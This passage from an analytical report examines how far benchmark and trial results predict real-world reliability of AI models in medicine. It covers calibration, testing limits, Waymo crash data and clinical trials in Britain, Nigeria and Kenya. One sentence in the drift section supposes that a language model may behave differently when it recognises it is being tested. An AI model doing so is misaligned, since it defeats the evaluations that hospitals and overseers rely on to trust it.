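A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a confidence of 80%, and likewise at other levels. To measure this, testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, then gives another 500 with 70% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 · 0.05 + 0.5 · 0.10, or 7.5 percentage points.

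Good calibration does not guarantee that a doctor using a model can tell which of its answers to check. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the doctor find the errors. That requires discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse.

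*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can judge their own work on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. The agents could try their solutions on some cases but were scored on hidden ones. Afterwards, each of the 14 models used the logs of its runs to forecast its hidden scores, giving a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time. The true score fell within the range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%, so nearly all the misses were overestimates. On average, the models overestimated their scores by 21 points out of 100.

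The agents' solutions scored about 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases the agents could see, while the models expected a drop of only 5.5 points. On two tasks, the researchers gave agents an extra hour and told some of them to test every change against the visible cases. Those agents handed in their old solution unchanged more often, but scored no better than agents given a neutral instruction. Their checks covered only the kinds of cases they already had.

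The agents were better at comparing their own attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest visible-case score out of eight raised the hidden-case score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the largest possible gain. Cole and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for leading models and deliberately made some hidden cases different from the visible ones, so overconfidence may be milder in routine work.

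### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose a hospital will accept a model only if it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

With p = 1/10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 50 X-rays a day, that would take 600 days. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,400 trials. A perfect score on 420 images, the size of CheXNet's test set, would show only that the error rate was below about 0.7%.

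As with any test set, the trials must be a random sample of the cases the model will meet, with known correct answers.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

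*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to measure very low failure rates by testing. If the probability of failure on a 10-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

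Fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem, because the most frequent ones appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one program Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the last fault that needed fixing to meet the aircraft requirement would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

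They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. A program that handles one input a day in use, but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.3 years of testing. An X-ray classifier is closer to this case than an autopilot is, since a computer can run it on thousands of stored images in an hour, although finding out the correct diagnoses takes longer.

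Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and a 10% chance of another 9,000. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure must first see a billion hours without failure, or have other strong reasons for confidence.

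They considered several such reasons and found them too weak. A development method that has succeeded five times out of five justifies only about 86% confidence that the sixth product will succeed. Running several separately written programs and comparing their answers helps less than it seems to, because an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for the others. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

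Littlewood and Strigini (2011) review the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and maintain that the basic message still holds. Faster computers allow much more simulated testing, but confidence then depends on whether the simulation is realistic and the program that marks the results is correct. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

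The argument is strong for aircraft but does not rule out useful evidence about jobs in which people often fail, such as surgery and driving. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk.

### Crash data from driverless cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the taxis drove about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Chance cannot explain this difference, since 64 crashes imply an underlying rate for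 Waymo of between roughly 1.0 and 1.6.

Waymo's own data cover about 271 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate. They are also consistent with Butler and Finelli's argument. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, 1.28 crashes per million miles is one crash in about 31,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability, a level that testing can establish. However, much of the evidence came from carrying passengers on public roads, so it did not exist when the service began.

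Deaths are much harder to assess because they are so rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average. It would take 300 million driverless miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower rate, and 600 million to show that their rate is half as high. Waymo's 271 million miles would not be enough even with no fatal crashes.

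The crash comparison has other limits. Researchers judged from written descriptions which of Waymo's crashes a reasonable person would have reported, while the human figures include only crashes that people did report. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the data are weak evidence about other roads. The data also cover several years of software versions, and an update can introduce new faults.

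### Making an imperfect model dependable

A hospital can sometimes rely on a model that makes many errors if something catches them before they cause harm. One way is to let the model abstain when its confidence is low and have a radiologist read those cases instead. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and the hospital sends the 200 with the lowest confidence to a radiologist. If those include 80 of the errors, 20 remain among the other 800, an error rate of 2.5%. If the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 200 will include only about 20 of the errors, and the error rate among the rest will still be about 10%. Abstention therefore depends on discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and the hospital should measure discrimination on its own cases.

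*Humanity's First Exam* counts a refusal as a failure, just like a wrong answer. This makes sense for simple questions that a model should be able to answer, but in a hospital, a refusal that sends the case to a doctor is usually much less harmful than a confident mistake.

An unreliable model can also be useful if a person checks every answer. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is why programmers could widely adopt AI coding assistants that were far from reliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. A radiologist who catches nine in ten of a model's errors would reduce an error rate of 10% to 1%. But the radiologist may struggle with the same X-rays as the model, or check less carefully because the model is usually right. And if checking takes as long as reading the X-ray from scratch, the model saves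 no time.

Automatic verification works best where a program can recognise a correct answer. A mathematical proof checker, for example, rejects invalid proofs, so a model that proves a theorem on only 10% of independent tries has a 95% chance of producing an accepted proof within 29 tries. Pass@k is the right measure here, and a low success rate mainly adds time and expense.

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers is much less useful. Suppose a model is right on 10% of tries, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tries, it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so only 69% of accepted answers are right. In *OWE-Bench*, one software attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden cases. Hospitals have no equivalent of a proof checker for pneumonia, so they have to rely on abstention, human checking and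 follow-up tests.

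## From a correct answer to a better outcome

A correct answer helps a patient only if somebody receives it, believes it and does something useful because of it. A hospital manager who expects a more accurate model to improve patients' outcomes assumes that all three happen (Premise 6).

### The chain from case to outcome

For a model to improve an outcome, someone has to describe the case to it in words or with an image, the model has to answer correctly, the user has to understand the answer and act on it, and the action has to help. Benchmark makers usually write the description themselves and score only the answer, so a model can score well even if every other step fails in deployment.

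Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia and a model flags 90 of them. Doctors see 80% of those flags in time, which leaves 72 patients. Doctors would have found the pneumonia in three quarters of these patients anyway, so the flags change treatment for only 18. If the change helps half of them, 9 patients benefit. A model that flagged 95 of the 100 would raise this number to 9.5, but it would rise to about 11 if doctors saw all 90 of the original flags in time.

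A benchmark score does not account for the 54 patients whose pneumonia the doctors would have found without help. To do so, researchers need a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors don't use the model.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

A well-known early example is a Google model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had done about as well as specialists in tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports observations of nurses using it at 11 clinics in Thailand. The developers had set the system to reject poor photographs rather than risk a wrong answer, and it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Some clinics had no room dark enough for good photographs. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, and slow internet connections delayed results for others.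 Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the possible extra journey.

Rejecting doubtful cases is a sensible way to make a model dependable if a specialist is nearby. In these clinics, a rejection could mean a day's travel for the patient. The study did not measure whether patients' eyesight benefited, so it shows how the steps between a correct answer and a better outcome can fail, but not how much good the screening did overall.

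### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

The most detailed evidence on the whole process, from describing a problem to a chatbot to deciding what to do, comes from a randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient and said what kind of care they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions had influenced that choice.

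The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Participants got credit on the second question if they named any condition on the list. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

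The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used them named one in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its success rate at a little under half. Chatbot users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

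The result for level of care matters more, because a patient who calls an ambulance in time doesn't need to know the name of the disease. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so the fall was much smaller than for conditions. The fall on conditions may also be somewhat exaggerated, because participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed more would have had more chances to match one. Neither point explains why people with a chatbot named relevant conditions less often than people without one.

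### Where the conversations broke down

Some of the loss occurred before the models answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 participants had left out important information in their first message, though seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. In one pair of conversations about bleeding around the brain, both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

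Doctors learn to ask for such details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Anyone who writes a complete scenario for a model has already done the doctor's work of gathering these details.

The models also made mistakes. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

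Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, but about one third of final responses contained one. Conversations included an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, but its users named the fewest. The differences between models in how often they mentioned relevant conditions were within the margin of error.

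### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues tested whether a licensing exam would have predicted these failures. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared the models' scores with the participants' results, scenario by scenario. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. The exam tests only the model's answer, and most of the failures in the trial came from the steps before and after that answer.

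Simulated patients predicted real users' results poorly, even though they also had to hold a conversation. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use plain language and no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the human results. Their scores on conditions had no relationship to real users' scores in the same scenarios, and their scores on level of care had only a weak one.

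The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none. One language model playing every patient cannot easily reproduce the different ways 1,298 people forget symptoms, ask leading questions or doubt the answer. One human participant held back information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

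### Splitting the fall from 95% to 34%

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate how much each link contributed. They started from the benchmark condition and made it more realistic one step at a time:

| Condition | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the doctors' full scenario | 95% | |
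| Model reads a single message written by a participant | 83% | 12 |
| Model converses with a participant | 64% | 19 |
| Participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

The first two losses total 31 points and come from what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions. Researchers can test these assumptions with conversation records, so a more realistic benchmark could capture them. The last 30 points come from outcome assumptions, which require people to test because they concern what people do with an answer.

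The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a model could find the condition in 90% of conversations with someone who passed on all the facts in the doctors' scenario. If the researchers had introduced conversation first, they would have attributed 5 points to it and 26 to how participants described the case. As Raman and colleagues point out, the two would still have totaled 31.

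Putting the participant's decision first could also change the even split. Final answers were right 53% as often as the models' suggestions (34 divided by 64). If the same proportion applied to suggestions that were right 95% of the time, this step would lower accuracy from 95% to about 50.5%. The participants' decisions would then account for 44.5 percentage points of the loss and everything else for 16.5. Raman and colleagues present the breakdown as an illustration and do not expect its numbers to hold elsewhere. In either order, a large part of the loss happens after the model has responded, so tests of its answers cannot detect it.

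### Older models and invented cases

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. A newer model might produce better questions and clearer advice. The participants were also healthy people who read about invented patients and were paid £2.25. Someone in real pain can answer questions about it that a written scenario does not cover, and has more reason to take care. They may also be frightened or confused, however.

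Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. The closest is a Chinese trial with 6,360 participants, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compared DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be public. Other studies of newer models cover only some of the steps between a correct answer and a better outcome.

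*SymptomAI* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on descriptions from laypeople. Gemini's first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis for 91.5% of 50 short written cases designed for testing symptom checkers, and for 72.6% of 1,228 free conversations. Poor descriptions may not explain the whole difference, because the real cases may have been harder in other ways. Gemini was still useful at 72.6%, and the drop was smaller than the one that occurred in the British trial before participants made their choice.

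*MedDialBench* examined which kinds of patient cause the most trouble. *MedDialBench* (2026) used simulated patients with various awkward habits and measured how often each model reached the right diagnosis:

| Simulated patient | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4% | 90.6% | 77.6% |
| Vague | 81.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% |
| Withholds information | 74.1% | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| Invents symptoms | 63.5% | 60.0% | 55.3% |

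False information from patients affected the models' scores, while vague language hardly did. Gemini scored highest with ordinary patients but fell behind GPT-5.4 when patients invented symptoms. The patients were again simulated, so the table is better evidence of the models' weaknesses than of how often real patients would expose them.

Errors are more likely in harder cases. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which they had to diagnose by conducting the consultation themselves. The best model, GLM 5.3 Flash, reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4% of cases. A stronger model might do considerably better.

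Artificial conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. A study in Nature Medicine reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that, unlike a normal conversation, the test forced the model to choose one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions.

There is better evidence that the design of the conversation matters. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 802 American adults to different assistants for preparing a visit to the doctor. Both clinicians and users rated the assistants that followed a structured procedure higher than a plain chatbot. Because all the assistants ran on the same language model, a benchmark score for that model could not have predicted the difference.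 Users' ratings were a poor guide to clinicians' ratings, as the two were not significantly correlated. The study did not measure health outcomes.

Google has also tried a chatbot that takes medical histories from real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. The study included only 98 patients at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it shows that the chatbot can take histories under supervision, but not that patients are better off.

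### Advice for health workers in Nigeria

A professional should be better at using an LLM than a member of the public. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The workers had three-year diplomas, and in understaffed clinics such workers are often the only provider a patient sees.

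For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model, and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and rated both of the worker's plans without being told which was which. Because of a software error, this blinding worked for only 491 patients, so the ratings cover only those patients.

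The workers reported that the advice had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%, their diagnoses for 41% and their choice of tests for 33%.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revision lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from 38.3% to 35.8%. The share with a missing diagnosis did not change.

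Laboratory tests gave a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anybody had ordered them. In the table below, an unproductive test is one ordered for a patient who had no relevant symptoms or whose result was negative, and a missed case is a patient with a positive result for whom the worker had not ordered the test:

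| Condition | Unproductive tests, before and after advice | Missed cases, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 52.2% → 48.3% | 0.3% → 0.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.1% → 10.7% | 3.7% → 3.4% |
| Anaemia | 8.2% → 13.4% | 10.0% → 9.8% |

The advice led workers to order fewer unproductive tests for malaria and more for the other two conditions, without finding significantly more cases of any of the three. One of the 27 extra anaemia tests was positive. One malaria case was missed because a worker misunderstood the model's advice to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker removed the test from the plan and left the malaria drug in.

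A third group of judges, university doctors, read the written notes for 59 of the patients and found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. But the on-site physicians saw no significant improvement for the same patients. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more care. The university doctors may have better understood the long-term risk, and the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep up the treatment. If the researchers had relied on written notes alone, as many studies do, they would have reported a clear success.

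The physicians are not a perfect standard either, since they failed to order tests for as many of the anaemia cases as the health workers did. Because physicians treated every patient, the study could not show what would have happened to patients under the revised plans.

### Treatment failure in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed patients after treatment. The trial took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read the officer's notes during the consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

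The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failure meant that a patient, within 14 days, returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

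The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For events as rare as these, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the two failure rates. An odds ratio of 0.77 therefore means about 23% fewer failures with the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

Such a reversal can occur when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Suppose one clinic has 1,000 patients with the tool and 100 without it, with failure rates of 3% and 4%. A second clinic has 100 patients with the tool and 1,000 without it, with failure rates of 1% and 1.5%. The tool does better in both clinics, but the combined failure rate is 2.8% with it and 1.7% without it, because most patients with the tool are at the clinic with higher failure rates. The Kenyan groups were also uneven, and one clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it.

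The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with anything from 45% fewer failures to 8% more. Agweyu and colleagues translate this into a range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore showed neither that the tool reduces treatment failure nor that it has no effect. The results make a large benefit or a large increase in failures unlikely, but a modest benefit is still quite possible.

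The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably, since its designers had planned for a fall from 2% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% takes about 17,300 patients in each group. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the designers multiplied that number by 1.5, which brings the total for both groups to roughly 52,000. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

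The tool clearly improved the written record. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they rated the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the tool did not clearly improve the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or the treatment of high blood pressure. Better notes may improve health over a period longer than 14 days. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the officer does, which limits how much any advice can achieve.

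These clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might help more where care is worse. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the results appeared in 2026. Penda Health received computing credits and technical guidance from OpenAI, which had no role in the design or analysis of the trial.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Suppose that a doctor is right about 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses, a model is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases. In 18% only the model is right, and in 8% only the doctor is. The doctor's final accuracy depends on what happens in those disagreements:

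| How the doctor handles disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never follows the model | 80% |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 85% |
| Always follows it | 90% |
| Follows it in 80% of cases where it is right and 30% where it is wrong | 92% |

Only the last doctor does better than the model alone, and doing so requires some ability to tell good advice from bad. The Nigerian health workers showed very little of this ability. The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. In the example, a doctor who followed advice at those rates would be right 84% of the time, six points below the model alone.

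Better information would not have solved this. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's record of each patient's symptoms instead of the workers', its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

In Kenya, under-reliance seems to have been the larger problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, most of the unjustified decisions were probably failures to follow it fully.

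Radiologists can have the same difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. That result may matter more to a hospital manager choosing an X-ray model than a difference of a few points in AUC.

Over-reliance is harder to notice because the user and the model agree. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both over-reliance and a gain in accuracy. In the British trial, one participant justified a choice by saying the AI had seemed confident. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. About half of the 63 had followed the advice, and about a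 fifth had checked it elsewhere. Both shares were lower than for search engines and health websites, so these users were not unusually trusting, but few would have caught an error.

People sometimes use good advice well. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students worked from prepared cases, so they did not have to find out which symptoms mattered, and they knew enough medicine to judge the model's suggestions. To check whether its radiologists use a model this well, a hospital could record their reading of each X-ray before and after they see the model's answer, then compare both readings with the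 final diagnosis.

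## Drift, feedback and behaviour under test

A hospital may test a model for a few months and then use it for years. Relying on the test result for that long assumes that it stays true after release (Premise 7), but it may not if the hospital changes or doctors act on the predictions. A language model's test result may also be misleading from the start if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

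### Declines in clinical models over time

Drift is a distribution shift that happens over time. EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a heart surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital, is a well-documented case. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives figures from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| Period | Average predicted risk | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
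| Start (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

By the end, the average prediction was 2.7 times the actual death rate. A hospital with a death rate of 5%, almost twice the average, could still have appeared to do better than expected if it compared its results with EuroSCORE's predictions.

The same paper describes several models, from logistic regression to neural networks, that Davis and colleagues trained on 2003 data to predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. The models' AUC stayed at about 0.75 up to 2012, so they ranked patients by risk as well as before. But they increasingly overestimated the risk, while the actual rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

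AUC does not detect this kind of error. If a model predicted twice every patient's real risk, the order of the patients and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but doctors who treat every patient with a predicted risk above 10% would start treating those whose real risk was just over 5%.

Statisticians check for such errors by fitting a line between a model's predictions and what happened:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b · (log-odds that the model predicted)

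A well-calibrated model has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the intercept falls to −1 while the slope stays at 1, a prediction of 20% corresponds to a real risk of about 8%, and one of 50% to about 27%. A hospital using the model can then correct every prediction by changing one number. If the importance of individual risk factors has changed, the hospital may have to re-estimate the whole model.

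*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found the milder problem in intensive care records from Silesia between 2010 and 2020. The model continued to rank patients about as well as before, and the calibration slope b stayed near 1, but the intercept a shifted and the model predicted too many deaths in the last part of the period. The problem was no worse even though 15 of the 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death changed significantly, because those changes partly cancelled out.

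A model's ranking of patients by risk can also get worse over time. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, the AUC of every cardiovascular risk model fell as the patients' records got further from the reference period of 1999–2000. The fall was larger for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease.

Poor results on later patients can have causes other than drift. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model that kept an AUC of 0.88 on 152 later patients but gave probabilities that were too high and too extreme. The researchers found no significant change in the patients or in how common thirst was. Extreme probabilities are a common sign of overfitting, so the model may have been faulty from the start.

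### Changes in measurement and model version

Drift can also come from the hospital's equipment and records. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples in which a change in how staff measured a risk factor made predictions less accurate. One response is to update the model regularly. The developers of QRISK, a British model of heart disease risk, do this every year.

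Commercial language models may themselves change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's leading models, notes that launch scores apply to the version tested at that time. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI added information about two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the report. Fifteen days later it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers updated versions of both. A hospital that had tested GPT-6 Sol in September would have had no direct evidence about the October version.

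### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. The ordinary definition of risk assumes that the distribution D stays the same whichever model people use. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), the distribution depends on the model. With the notation slightly changed, the performative risk of a model f is

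PR(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from D(f)

Here D(f) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on f's predictions. A benchmark cannot estimate this risk if its makers collected the cases before anyone used the model.

Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without early treatment, and an alert flags 80 of them. Its sensitivity is 80%. Doctors then treat the flagged patients, and the treatment saves half of them. Only 60 patients now deteriorate, 40 of whom the alert had flagged, so the records show a sensitivity of 67%. The measured sensitivity fell because the alert worked, and it would fall further with a better treatment:

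| Share of flagged patients saved | Patients who deteriorate | Of these, flagged | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Half | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 90% | 28 | 8 | 29% |
| All | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Precision falls too. If the alert also flags 120 patients who would have been fine anyway, its precision is 40% before anyone acts on it and 20% once treatment stops half of the 80 from deteriorating. A manager who saw only these figures might turn off an alert that was preventing 40 deteriorations.

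A harmful prediction can look more accurate than it was if acting on it helps cause the predicted outcome. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, and 60 of them would die with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction and 95 die, the model appears to have been right about 95 of them rather than 60, because the 35 extra deaths count as correct predictions.

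Researchers have better evidence for the logic of these effects than for their size in hospitals. Perdomo and colleagues' paper contains proofs and a simulation of loan applicants but no clinical data. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating the T-MACS model, warns that using the model can lower its measured performance but does not estimate the drop. The effect depends on how much the predictions change care. If treatment saved only 5% of the flagged patients in the example, measured sensitivity would fall by less than one percentage point. The tool in the Kenyan trial had no clear effect on treatment failure, so it probably would not have distorted its own records much.

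### Why retraining can make a model worse

Developers often respond to drift by retraining the model on recent records. But if doctors have been acting on the model's predictions, those records reflect the treatment it prompted. Suppose 40% of patients with rapid breathing deteriorate without early treatment, but only 10% do with it. Among other patients, 15% deteriorate. The original model flags rapid breathing, and doctors treat everyone it flags early. A model retrained on the new records would assign patients with rapid breathing a lower risk than the others and stop flagging them. If doctors relied on the alert to decide whom to treat early, the deterioration rate among patients with rapid breathing would return to 40%.

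Recording who received early treatment would not fully solve this. If every patient with rapid breathing received it, the new records contain no similar untreated patients whose outcomes could show what the treatment prevented.

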